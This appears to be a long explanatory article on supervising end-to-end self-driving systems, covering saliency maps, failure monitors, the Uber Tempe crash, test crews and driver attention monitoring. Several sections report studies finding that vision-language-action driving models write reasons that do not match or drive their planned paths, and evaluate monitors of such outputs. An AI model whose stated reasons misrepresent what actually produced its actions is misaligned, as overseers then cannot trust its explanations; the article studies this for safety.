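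The problem has persisted since 2019. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes it as a standing hazard of imitation learning. One well-known form is the inertia problem, in which a network that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. According to the paper, each form has so far needed its own fix, unless developers use the general but expensive method of repeatedly asking an expert for the correct action.

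### What maps miss

An attention map shows which parts of the image the network's output is sensitive to, but not how the network interpreted them. Suppose a cyclist is about to cross and the map is bright over the bicycle. The map could look the same whether the network predicted that the cyclist would cross or that the cyclist would wait. If the map shows only the size of each pixel's influence, it also doesn't show whether the cyclist made the network steer left or right.

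Researchers sometimes score attention maps by how well they match what a person would consider important. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn, in *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, divide the area where the map and the real object overlap by the total area the two cover. In one simulated town, their model scored 0.41 for overlap with the road, while an older model scored 0.02. A map with a high score is easier to read, but the score doesn't show that the highlighted area influenced the driving. Showing that would take a test like Kim and Canny's.

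Some saliency methods fail a more basic test. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that describes the network should change completely.

Plain gradient maps changed after the randomisation, as did maps from Grad-CAM, which uses the gradient at the network's last convolutional layer. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values while computing the gradient, stayed almost the same and closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without a trained network. Other methods gave mixed results. Maps from Integrated Gradients, for example, still showed the outline of a bird but lost the pattern of positive and negative values.

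These experiments used image classifiers rather than driving networks, and researchers disagree about what they show. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the choice of task can distort the comparison. On tasks designed to avoid this, Guided Backpropagation did as well as plain gradients. This result weakens the case against that method, but an engineer still can't judge a map by how sensible it looks. A map might outline a pedestrian neatly because pedestrians have clear edges.

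### Using maps to predict failures

Software can also monitor the maps in place of a person. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) tested this in a driving simulator on DAVE-2, a lane-keeping network from NVIDIA. In normal driving, the network's maps were bright along the edges of the lane, but shortly before the car left the road, more of the brightness was often in the background.

ThirdEye computes a SmoothGrad map for each frame and reduces it to a single number. The researchers tried three scores: the map's average brightness, its change from the previous map, and the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, a network that compresses a map and then reconstructs it. The autoencoder was trained only on maps from normal driving, so it reconstructs unusual ones poorly. ThirdEye raises an alarm when the score for a short stretch of driving exceeds a threshold.

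The test set contained 349 failures, and in each one the car left the track. About a third happened in rain, snow, fog or darkness that the network had not seen in training. The rest came from networks that the researchers had deliberately damaged, for example by training them on wrongly labelled data.

The best version used the change between maps and took the highest score in each one-second window. It caught 98% of failures three seconds ahead, but its precision was 44%, so 56 of every 100 alarms were false. Precision was 69% for the damaged networks but only about 30% for bad weather and light. SelfOracle, an earlier monitor that uses only the camera images, caught 75% of failures three seconds ahead, with a precision of 27%.

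False alarms would be a bigger problem on the road, where failures are much rarer than in this test set. Stocco and colleagues chose the threshold so that about 5% of normal windows would exceed it. At that rate, a monitor that checked one window a second would raise three false alarms a minute on average. A higher threshold would cause fewer false alarms but miss more failures. The study tested only one lane-keeping network and had no human driver to respond to the alarms.

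### Models that give reasons in words

A sentence can express things that a heat map can't, such as that the car is slowing because a cyclist may cross. LINGO-2, which the British company Wayve presented in 2024, produces a spoken-style commentary as well as a path. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, whose weights are public, also produce text along with a path. Alpamayo 1.5, from March 2026, has 10 billion parameters and writes a short reason before it outputs a path for the next 6.4 seconds. NVIDIA released a successor, Alpamayo 2 Super, in August, but the tests described here used the earlier models.

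Researchers call these vision-language-action models because they take in pictures, process language and output driving actions. Their design doesn't guarantee that the explanations they write give the real reasons for their actions. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, points out that some models compute the text and the path from the same visual features, without making the path depend on the text. Long written reasoning is also too slow for real-time driving, so developers have an incentive to shorten or bypass it.

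*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model arrived at its action. Training a model to write reasons may improve its paths even if the reasons are unfaithful. In a comparison of two versions of Alpamayo on 200 scenes, further training often made the paths more accurate while the written reasons stayed the same or got worse.

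### Whether the words match the scene and the path

Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, collected 150 sentences from Alpamayo 1.5 in simulated drives, together with the path that followed each one. They first judged the sentences without looking at the paths and found a third unreliable, usually because they contained a claim the picture did not support. In one, the reason given for the plan was the need to keep distance from the vehicle ahead, but that vehicle was in the next lane.

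The sentences were most reliable for routine driving. Sixty-one of the 75 sentences about keeping the lane passed, compared with 16 of 42 about changing lanes and 3 of 8 about yielding.

Yu and colleagues then compared the 100 reliable sentences with their paths. In 26 cases, the path did not match the manoeuvre in the sentence. Seven of these paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. A mismatch is therefore a warning sign, although most mismatches were harmless. The researchers chose the scenes for variety, so the rates don't apply to ordinary driving. Also, one person labelled most of the examples.

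Foutter and colleagues used an image generator to add hazards such as fires, wrong-way vehicles and falling cyclists to 66 real scenes. Alpamayo 1.5's text was an appropriate response in 16.9% of cases, and its path was appropriate in 15.4%. Both were appropriate and consistent with each other in only 4.6%, or about three scenes. In one scene, the model's text described the car yielding to a cyclist, but its path included steering without slowing down. The model may have performed worse because the images were artificial, and another AI model scored the responses, so these percentages are a poor guide to its performance on real hazards.

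Checking whether a system's description matches the car's path is harder when the road curves. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the text described a nudge to the left around a rubbish bin, but the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's original heading because the road curved to the right. Relative to the centre of the lane, the car had moved from 0.96 metres right to 0.54 metres left, as the text described.

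*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) compares the side named in a model's text with the side on which its path ends. When Alpamayo 1.5's text specified left or right, the two matched in only 71 of 155 scenes, slightly worse than chance. Another model, AutoVLA, matched in 187 of 202 scenes on a different dataset. But the paper judges the side by the sideways position of the path's endpoint, which a bend in the road can easily shift more than a small move within the lane does. Some of Alpamayo's apparent contradictions may therefore be correct manoeuvres on curved roads.

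### Whether the words affect the path

Even if the words and the path agree, the words may not have influenced the path. Manalu and colleagues tested this by editing the text and having the model compute a new path from the same pictures. For example, they changed a sentence about nudging left around a truck into one about nudging right. Any change of wording can shift the path a little, so they also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

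effect of the meaning = shift after the edit − shift after the paraphrase

The researchers changed the decision in each model's text and compared how far the planned path moved with how far it moved when they blanked out all the cameras. Across four models, changing the text moved the path at most 19% as far as blanking the cameras did, with the maximum in Alpamayo 1.5. The researchers conclude that the connection between words and driving is weak, but blanking every camera is an extreme comparison. Changing the text moved the end of Alpamayo 1.5's path by 2.1 metres on average, which is enough to matter on the road.

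AutoVLA's path changed more when the researchers deleted its text than when they changed the decision the text stated. This is surprising because the model's text and path usually agreed. The likely explanation is that both follow from the same images and driving instructions, so they tend to agree even though the content of the text has little influence on the path.

On VLADriveBench, a benchmark cited by Yu and colleagues, Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning shaped its actions, while that of another model, ORION, did not. This is broadly compatible with Manalu and colleagues' measurements, in which Alpamayo 1.5 was the most sensitive to changes of meaning and reversing ORION's decision had no more effect than a paraphrase. The studies differ mainly in their threshold for a meaningful effect.

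Yu and colleagues also cite an experiment that disturbed the sensor inputs of an earlier model, Alpamayo-R1. The path changed 5.3 times as much when the written reason changed as when it stayed the same. However, *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) describes small image changes that altered the same model's actions, sometimes enough to cause a collision, without changing its stated reasons. A sudden change in the stated reason may therefore be a sign of trouble, but the path can be unsafe even when the reason stays the same.

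Developers can train driving models to be more consistent. Foutter and colleagues built a second model, Pinocchio, that checks whether a driving model's scene description, justification and path fit together, and they rewarded the driving model for passing these checks. On German roads, 61.4% of its outputs were fully consistent, compared with 43.4% for a model trained only for accurate paths. The more consistent model's paths were slightly less accurate. The researchers acknowledge that even perfect consistency wouldn't prove that the written reason produced the path.

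### A monitor that compares words and path

Yu and colleagues also tested whether software could use mismatches as a warning. Their best monitor gave a general-purpose language model, Claude Opus 5.5, the sentence, the path and the path's position relative to the lane. Among the 100 paths with reliable sentences, it flagged 7 of the 9 unsafe ones and 18 of the 91 safe ones, so about 7 in 10 alarms were false. The two unsafe paths it missed matched their sentences, and this kind of monitor isn't designed to catch such cases.

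The test was also easier than real use, because people had already removed the unreliable sentences. Speed is another obstacle. One of the language models took 3.75 seconds to check a typical path, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 52 metres. The only model that nearly kept up with ten paths a second raised 38 false alarms. Requiring two mismatches in a row could reduce false alarms, but the monitor then missed more real mismatches.

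### Whether maps or reasons help drivers take over

None of these experiments measured whether an attention map or a stated reason helps a person take over in time. Atakishiyev and colleagues wrote in 2024 that researchers had not yet rigorously explored how explanations affect safety in end-to-end driving. The 2026 tests provided much more evidence about whether the models' reasons are accurate, but they involved no drivers. Wang and colleagues did test drivers in silent failures, but showed them boxes and drawn paths rather than attention maps or stated reasons.

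There is some indirect evidence that explanations can help. Wang and colleagues cite studies in which explanations improved takeovers, especially after a takeover request. But they point out that researchers studying explanations have generally assumed that the system perceives the road correctly, which is often untrue in a silent failure. If the network has missed a pedestrian, its stated reason for continuing may be that the road is clear, which could reassure the driver just when they need to take over.

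Drivers also have little time to use either kind of explanation. Manalu and colleagues tested Alpamayo sentences such as "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side." At 240 words a minute, a driver needs almost 3 seconds to read that sentence, which is longer than the supervisor had with the 3-second path in the earlier example of the pedestrian without a box. A heat map may be quicker to look at, but the driver would still have to work out whether a bright patch means the car is going to stop.

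Stated reasons could be more useful when the car is moving slowly or waiting. If the car stops at a green light and the screen displays "pedestrian" as the reason, a driver who had overlooked the pedestrian might avoid an unnecessary takeover. The driver can look for the pedestrian, and should take over if nobody is there.

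## Test operators during development

A test crew of two can watch the road and the system's output at the same time. They don't need to work out why the car did something while they are driving, because engineers can do that later from the log.

### Running a test drive

One of the most detailed public descriptions of a test programme comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the death of a pedestrian struck by an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The NTSB examined the company's procedures as well as the crash. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes how Uber originally put two people in each car. The test operator sat in the driver's seat, watched the road and was ready to take over. A second employee, the "event tagger", sat in the passenger seat with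 a laptop, monitored the car's path and noted any unexpected behaviour.

Uber required the operator to keep both hands just above the steering wheel and a foot just above the brake pedal. The operator could take over by steering, braking or accelerating, or by pushing down a red knob on the centre console.

AVSC (2019), guidance from an industry group called the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, recommends that the crew check the tyres, lights and sensors before the car leaves the garage. Managers should also brief them beforehand on the route, the weather, the system's known limitations and any software changes since their last drive. Briefing them on software changes is particularly important for a learned driving system, because the crew may see no sign that retraining has changed its behaviour.

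In 2017, Uber replaced the tagger's laptop with a tablet on the centre console. While the car was moving, the tablet accepted only notes that took one or two touches. After the operator took over, it showed two icons for ten seconds. "Critical" meant a potentially hazardous situation, and "Autonomy" meant a non-hazardous one, usually one in which the system had merely done something odd. The operator pressed one if possible and reported the details after pulling over or finishing the route. The label records only the operator's opinion at the time, so it can't reliably identify unnecessary takeovers.

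After the trip, AVSC recommends a debriefing in which the crew describe new situations and odd behaviour to the engineers and check that every unplanned takeover was recorded. Some operators also supply training data. The duties listed in Wayve's job advertisement *Vehicle Safety Operator* include driving manually to provide examples for the network, supervising the network, and giving researchers feedback.

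### Replaying the log

A test car keeps a timestamped record of its sensor readings, speed, steering, and the system's outputs. Engineers can replay a takeover frame by frame, with the planned trajectory drawn over the camera picture and the operator's steering and braking shown alongside. They can see, for example, that the planned path ran through a cyclist for eight cycles in a row and was just starting to bend away when the operator braked.

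The log of an end-to-end model lacks the readable values that modules pass to one another in a modular system. Engineers can still run masking tests on the recording, for instance by blanking out a cyclist to see whether the model's output changes. These tests can take as long as necessary because they are run after the drive.

Engineers can also feed the recording to a newer version of the software, but this works only until the new version would have driven differently. If it brakes earlier than the real car did, the recording still shows the car approaching the cyclist at the original speed. Engineers then need a simulator to calculate what the sensors would have detected from the car's new position.

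Uber simulated the Tempe crash using its software from September 2018, six months after the crash. According to the NTSB, the simulated car detected the pedestrian from 88 metres away, started braking more than 4 seconds before the time of the original impact, and avoided the crash. This is weak evidence about the new software in general, because Uber had changed it with this crash in mind.

### Shadow mode

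In shadow mode, a person drives while the system receives the sensor data and plans silently. Its plans don't reach the steering or the brakes. Software compares them with what the person did and saves the recording when the two differ by more than a threshold. If *p*(*t*) is the position the system planned for *t* seconds ahead and *h*(*t*) is where the person had actually taken the car by then, the difference is

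*d*(*t*) = |*p*(*t*) − *h*(*t*)|

Suppose a person driving at 50 km/h brakes for a pedestrian at 4 metres per second squared, while the system plans to continue at the same speed. Two seconds later, the car is 8 metres behind the planned position. A 2-metre threshold would flag this gap, and engineers could check whether the network had missed the pedestrian. The same comparison finds places where the system would have braked hard for a shadow. SAE International (2020) accepts shadow mode as one way to check developmental software that a company adds to a test vehicle.

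Some of the differences are not system errors. The person may have braked late or overtaken a van that the system would reasonably have waited behind. Engineers therefore have to sort the recordings, and a low threshold produces far more recordings than they can review.

A bigger limitation is that the person driving keeps returning the car to a good position. Suppose a fault in the network would move the car 5 centimetres to the right every second. In shadow mode, each plan starts from wherever the person has placed the car, so a 3-second plan ends only 15 centimetres off, an error too small for the software to flag. If the network were driving, the error would accumulate, and a car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane would reach the line after 16 seconds. By then, its cameras would also show the road from an angle that is rare in recordings of good driving, and the network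 might steer even worse.

De Haan and colleagues describe an imaginary network that brakes only when the dashboard brake light is on. Shadow mode would also hide this fault, because the person always brakes first, which turns on the light.

Other road users also respond to the person's driving rather than to the system's plan. If the person waited when the system would have pulled out, the log can't show whether the approaching car would have slowed down. To find out, the company has to let the system drive, with someone ready to correct it.

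### What the system detected in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Uber's modified Volvo XC90 was driving itself around an 18-kilometre test loop with one operator on board. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road from the left at a place with no crosswalk. The road was dry and lit by streetlights. The car was travelling at about 71 km/h when its radar first detected her, and it hit her at 63 km/h. She died at the scene.

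Uber's system was modular, so the log contains a readable classification and predicted path for each moment. The table follows the NTSB's timeline.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane to the left |
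| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; too late to steer around; the system holds back braking for one second |
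| 0.2 | Bicycle | Still in the car's path; the system sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |

The sensors tracked Herzberg for more than 5 seconds, but the system never recognized that she was walking across the road. It used an object's earlier positions to predict its movement, but discarded those positions whenever the object's classification changed. It then treated an unknown object as stationary and usually assumed that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. The designers had not included crossing outside a crosswalk among a pedestrian's likely goals. The system could still have predicted such a crossing from the movement of someone it consistently classified as a pedestrian, but it never classified Herzberg as one.

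This was an ordinary situation. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers, and Uber trained its operators to expect them.

### The braking that Uber had disabled

Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. So when the system calculated that avoiding a collision would take more than 7 metres per second squared of braking, or a very abrupt onset, it delayed braking for one second. During that second, the system checked the hazard and the operator was supposed to take over, but the system did not alert them. If braking within those limits could still prevent the collision after that, the car braked. If not, the system sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. It would not brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

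The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the one-second pause began. Stopping in that distance would have required braking at about 8.4 metres per second squared, which was above Uber's limit but below the 9 that police found the car could achieve on that road. Because brakes take time to build up force, the car might still have hit her, but at a much lower speed.

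The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber disabled both whenever its own system was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brake unit could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. Thatcham Research, a British test organisation, also re-created the crash on a closed course with a standard XC90, which either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

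### The operator and the missing colleague

The Volvo's automatic braking was disabled and Uber's own was limited, so the operator was the main protection in an emergency. She was streaming a television show on her phone, which she had placed low on the centre console. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards it. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. The final glance began 6 seconds before the impact and lasted 5 seconds. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

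She told investigators she had been using the tablet, but its records show no interaction at that time. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time to prevent the crash.

The operator had completed Uber's three-week training and had driven this loop 73 times with the system engaged, so lack of experience was not the problem. Earlier in the same trip, she took control 3 seconds after the system sounded an alert that it was disengaging. She could respond to a takeover request, but the system gave no alert of the failure that killed Herzberg until 0.2 seconds before impact.

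About five months before the crash, Uber had removed the second person from its cars. It said that the tablet had made note-taking simple enough for one operator, and that the change allowed it to run more test vehicles. Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, used two people per car, according to Fortune (2019). The NTSB concluded that Uber had given the remaining operator more to do and removed a safeguard. A colleague in the next seat might have spotted the pedestrian. Sitting next to someone also reminds an operator of the job, and the operator probably would not have watched a television show with a colleague there.

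The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed several contributing factors, including Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency. The others were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

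The NTSB describes the operator's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less carefully when it rarely fails. This is plausible, but the stream started at 9:16 p.m., about three minutes before the car entered the public road. The case is therefore better evidence about poor enforcement than about how long a conscientious person can stay alert.

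Uber banned phones and had a camera pointing at the operator, but managers rarely watched the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber fired nine of them and gave the other nine more training. The true number of violators was probably higher. Investigators found no sign that anyone had ever checked this operator's recordings.

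When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it went back to two people per car. A new camera system sounded a chime when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a manager. Uber kept the Volvo's emergency braking on, stopped holding back its own system's emergency braking, and limited the test speed to 40 km/h.

### What the operator could see and what only the log showed

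Investigators found a clear line of sight from the driver's seat to the pedestrian for the whole 5.6 seconds before the impact, although an attentive operator might not have noticed her until the car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before it. The operator could also have felt that the car was not braking for the pedestrian, but it was slowing very slightly for a planned right turn at the next junction, which someone might have mistaken for a response to her.

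The changing classifications, the discarded positions and the plan to steer around an "unknown object" were visible only in the log. While the car was moving, the tablet showed the route and the car's progress along it. Even a second person with a more detailed display would have had little chance of interpreting the changes in time. The operator also could not see the one-second pause in braking when they most needed to know about it.

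Engineers could have discovered some of these weaknesses without a crash. Replaying ordinary encounters with jaywalkers might have shown them that the system lost track of where people were going. Uber had deliberately limited the braking and disabled the Volvo systems before the drive. Cameras had recorded the phone use, but nobody had reviewed the video.

An operator therefore doesn't need to diagnose the system before taking over. Someone who saw Herzberg walking towards the car's lane and felt no braking would have had enough reason to take over, without knowing whether the system had classified her as a bicycle or a vehicle.

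### Guidance for test crews

The AVSC published its guidance in November 2019, eleven days before the NTSB adopted its report. The guidance is voluntary and applies to systems intended for Levels 4 and 5.

Candidates should have at least three years' driving experience, have no serious traffic violations in the past three years, and pass a drug test and a criminal background check. AVSC recommends choosing people who are interested in technology but not "naively confident" in it. Training starts in a classroom and moves to a closed course, where instructors deliberately make the system fail so that trainees can practise taking over. The guidance rules out deliberately causing failures on public roads. Trainees then supervise the system in traffic with an experienced colleague, and return for regular refresher training and tests.

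AVSC suggests a 15-minute break after every two hours of supervising. It sets no maximum shift but asks companies to adapt one from the federal limits for other jobs, such as 8 or 9 hours of flying for pilots and 11 hours of driving for truckers. These limits may be too generous for test operators, because a trucker has to keep steering while a test operator mostly watches. After the crash, Uber cut its limit from 10 hours in the driver's seat per shift to 4.

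AVSC also bans the operator from using personal electronic devices, and bans the second crew member from using them while the system is driving. Companies should monitor the operator's attention with alerts in the car or by periodically reviewing recordings. Uber already had a phone ban and a training programme before the Tempe crash, so regular monitoring is the measure most likely to have made a difference.

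The guidance recommends two people on board only during early-stage testing, but it acknowledges that operators have to stay vigilant for longer as failures become rarer. A company could therefore follow the guidance and remove the second person just as the first one's job becomes harder. AVSC suggests that monitoring the operator may matter more at that stage, but a camera watching the operator can't point out a pedestrian, as a second person could.

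In December 2020, SAE incorporated the AVSC guidance into its document J3018 and upgraded J3018 from an information report to a recommended practice. According to Safe Autonomy (2024), a blog on automated vehicle safety, J3018 covers training, workload, route selection, pre-trip checks, operator monitoring, debriefing and incident response. SAE also asks companies to pair novices with experienced testers and to report unexpected behaviour consistently, so that engineers can find the cause. A qualified person should assess the risk before anyone adjusts the software during a drive.

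J3018, SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing* (2020), covers the testing of Level 3 to 5 systems and excludes Level 2. This leaves a gap, since the operator of a Level 2 prototype has much the same job. The document also doesn't cover how companies should collect and keep data from the vehicle and the operator, although it notes that investigators may need the data after a crash.

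The December 2020 version of J3018 appears to be the latest, but SAE has since added a way to certify individuals. SAE International's *Automated Driving Fallback Test Driver Skill Certification* (July 2026) sets out examinations that test operators can take with approved examiners, so employers can check applicants' skills against a common standard. But the Tempe operator had passed her company's tests, and a certificate can't show whether someone will watch the road during a routine drive.

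Outside organizations can also check companies' procedures. AVSC announced in 2021 that the certification company TÜV SÜD had audited how the developer Argo AI selected, trained and oversaw its test operators. Uber and Waymo joined the consortium in 2023.

### Wayve's supervised rides in London

On 3 September 2026, Uber began offering rides in London in Ford Mustang Mach-Es driven by Wayve's system, which IoT Insider describes as end-to-end. Transport for London (TfL) approved up to 15 cars for a one-year trial. *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London* (Nordqvist, 2026) explains that a trained driver with a TfL private-hire licence sits behind the wheel on every trip and can take over. Because the system is under development, this driver is a test operator, although the passengers are paying customers.

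The conditions quoted in Highways Magazine require one such person, who must "oversee the trip and provide support or take over driving if needed". The quoted wording doesn't mention a second crew member. An operator working alone has nobody else to take notes or watch the system's output, and passengers may ask questions at a bad moment. Wayve (2026) gives passengers a screen showing the car's planned path. They might notice something odd on it, but they have no training and no duty to look. By contrast, Waymo was testing in London in 2026 with a driver at the wheel and no passengers, according to the London Assembly (2026).

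Wayve's job advertisement for test operators, which isn't specific to the Uber service, is stricter than AVSC on experience. Wayve asks for at least eight years of driving, no at-fault insurance claims in the past three years, and ongoing drug and alcohol tests. Shifts last nine hours, for example from 14:30 to 23:30, but the advertisement doesn't specify how much of that time an operator spends supervising.

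In the University of Warwick's *Professor Siddartha Khastgir, Head of Safe Autonomy at WMG, comments*, Khastgir says the immediate value of the London trial is the safety evidence it can generate. That evidence depends on the logs as much as on the operators, because the system may briefly plan something unsafe on a trip where the operator never takes over. Running the service without an operator would require a separate permit and TfL's consent.

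### Accounts from the driver's seat

Flower, Calvert and Parkhurst (2024), in *Experiences of the Safety Operator Role in the MultiCAV Project*, interviewed all six operators of an automated minibus that ran on public routes in Oxfordshire in 2023. All were experienced bus drivers. They mostly worked in pairs, and on the first route they swapped places every hour or two. Some were frightened when they first supervised the bus on real roads, but the fear soon passed.

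By the second route, which included roads with a 40 mph limit, the operators trusted the system more and took over for safety less often. They had learned where the bus tended to brake hard or swerve, and sometimes took over in advance to give passengers a smoother ride or to keep to the timetable. The log of such a takeover contains no error, because the operator prevented it, so engineers would need to ask the operator why they took over.

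None of the six operators reported difficulty concentrating, and most thought they could supervise for longer than two hours at a time. Most also felt confident enough to work without a colleague, and the company eventually let them choose whether to do so. The trial had no safety incidents or near misses. But Flower and colleagues did not measure the operators' attention or how quickly they took over, and people are poor judges of their own lapses. The operators also disagreed about what the system could do, even after training and weeks of experience.

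Dickmann (2025), in *Wayve's Embodied AI in Leonberg*, describes a ride through German towns in the passenger seat of a Wayve development car. Dickmann, an engineer with two decades of experience in automated driving, mentally prepared to intervene several times, such as when an oncoming van drifted towards the centre line. Taking over would have been sensible, but it was unnecessary because the car slowed early and handled the situation each time.

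Caroline Russell, who chairs the London Assembly's transport committee, took a 15-minute trip in a Wayve car in London and called it "very smooth, really quite dull" (Wright, *How will ‘robotaxis’ work in London?*). That is praise from a passenger, but an operator has to watch the same uneventful driving for hours and still be ready to brake within a second or two.

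## Keeping the driver's attention on the road

People get worse at noticing rare events the longer they watch for them, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer that moved round a plain dial in equal steps, and to press a key whenever it made a double step. They missed more double steps after the first half hour.

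A supervisor's attention may lapse because the task is so dull that the mind wanders, or because continuous watching is tiring even when nothing happens. Lapses are also harder to notice when supervising than when steering. If a person who is steering stops paying attention, the car drifts, and the driver notices and corrects it. A supervised car usually stays in its lane, so nothing reveals the lapse.

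A driver's vigilance declines within a single drive, but a break can restore it. A break doesn't cure automation complacency, which can build up over weeks, particularly as systems improve. The NTSB saw this complacency in the Tempe crash.

### Glances and distractions on real roads

Tiredness does not seem to be the main cause of inattention, because it would make drivers lose focus gradually, and their attention can shift as soon as they switch the system on. *Visual attention and steering wheel control* studied 16 Tesla owners on free-flowing highways using Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system, which steers, accelerates and brakes within a lane. Immediately after drivers switched it on, their glances down and towards the centre of the dashboard increased above 18%, and the proportion of hands-free driving rose by 32%. They had hardly had time to tire of supervising, and probably saw Autopilot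 as a chance to do something else.

In *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021) analysed 290 occasions when drivers switched Autopilot off themselves, without an emergency. Glances away from the road were longer with Autopilot on than with it off. The most frequent were glances down or at the centre of the dashboard that were unrelated to driving, and 22% of these lasted more than 2 seconds. A car at 110 km/h travels 61 metres in 2 seconds. Drivers also made fewer of the off-road glances that help with driving, and they didn't compensate by looking ahead for longer between glances.

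These figures describe the moments around a planned takeover. Drivers who are about to take control may be more attentive than they were ten minutes earlier, so the figures could understate how much people look away during a long, uneventful drive.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, has followed drivers over longer periods. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* describes a study of Pilot Assist, Volvo's Level 2 system. After a month, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel with Pilot Assist as when driving manually. The second ratio may be less alarming than it sounds, because people rarely let go of the wheel when driving manually.

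*Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (IIHS, 2024) describes a later study of Volvo drivers, run by IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab, which found that the change over time differed between drivers. Twenty-nine volunteers each drove a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. The researchers divided them into three groups because Volvo updated the software twice during the three years of data collection. All three groups ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with Pilot Assist than without it.

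The first two groups were more distracted in the second half of the month than in the first. The third group's distraction stayed about the same but was very high, with more than 30% of its time with Pilot Assist spent on such activities. This group had the newest attention reminders, but the researchers had also recruited it differently, choosing people who drove a lot on highways, so they couldn't say whether the software caused any of the differences between the groups. Drivers also chose when to use Pilot Assist, and some may have switched it on because they already wanted to do something else, such as eat a sandwich. The study therefore can't fully determine how much of the distraction the automation caused.

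### A month with attention reminders

Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, studied how drivers respond when a car tells them to pay attention. They lent 14 people with no experience of supervised driving systems a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. Twelve were men, and the average age was 39. Everyone received 30 minutes of instruction in the parked car and an hour on the road. Cameras recorded the driver, the screen and the road, and trained staff labelled the drivers' glances, hands and activities frame by frame.

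The volunteers drove a little more than 19,000 kilometres with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 reminders, or about one every 5 kilometres. They usually responded within about 3 seconds, and only 72 of the reminders escalated. Sixteen of these continued until the car locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. One person accounted for 12 of the lockouts, so the penalty evidently didn't deter that driver quickly.

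Between the first week and the fourth, initial reminders per mile rose by 26%, while the rate of escalated alerts fell by 64%. Despite the fall in escalated alerts, drivers became less attentive around the alerts they did receive. Video from 10 seconds before each alert to 10 seconds after it showed them spending more of the time looking away, doing other things or with both hands off the wheel as the month went on. They had learned to respond promptly to the reminder, and some then returned to what they had been doing.

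The safety effect is uncertain. Long lapses are more dangerous than short ones, so quick responses have some value. But IIHS points out that short lapses can become so frequent that the moments of attention between them are of little use. With only 14 drivers, one or two unusual people can shift the averages. The cars in these studies had highway systems from 2022 or earlier, and the Tesla did not use its driver-facing camera for monitoring. The percentages may therefore be quite different for current FSD, which drives in cities and checks the driver's eyes.

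### How a driver monitoring system works

Driver monitoring systems can use a torque sensor to measure whether the driver is twisting the steering wheel. The sensor can't detect a hand that rests on the wheel without turning it, and in about half of the alerts that Mueller and colleagues recorded, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel. Some cars instead have a touch-sensitive wheel, which can detect a resting hand but still shows only where the hands are. Newer systems add a camera that faces the driver.

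Software finds the driver's face in each camera image, estimates which way the head is pointing, and adds the angle of the eyes within the head. For example, a driver whose head is turned 20 degrees to the right and whose eyes are turned 15 degrees back to the left is looking 5 degrees to the right of straight ahead. The driver is still watching the road, although the head angle alone would suggest otherwise.

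The software compares the line of sight with a set of zones, such as the road ahead, the mirrors and the centre screen. If the estimate is off by 5 degrees, the software can still distinguish the road from the driver's lap. At 40 metres, however, the same error shifts the estimated point of gaze 3.5 metres to one side, so the software can't determine whether the driver is looking at a cyclist or at the parked car next to the cyclist.

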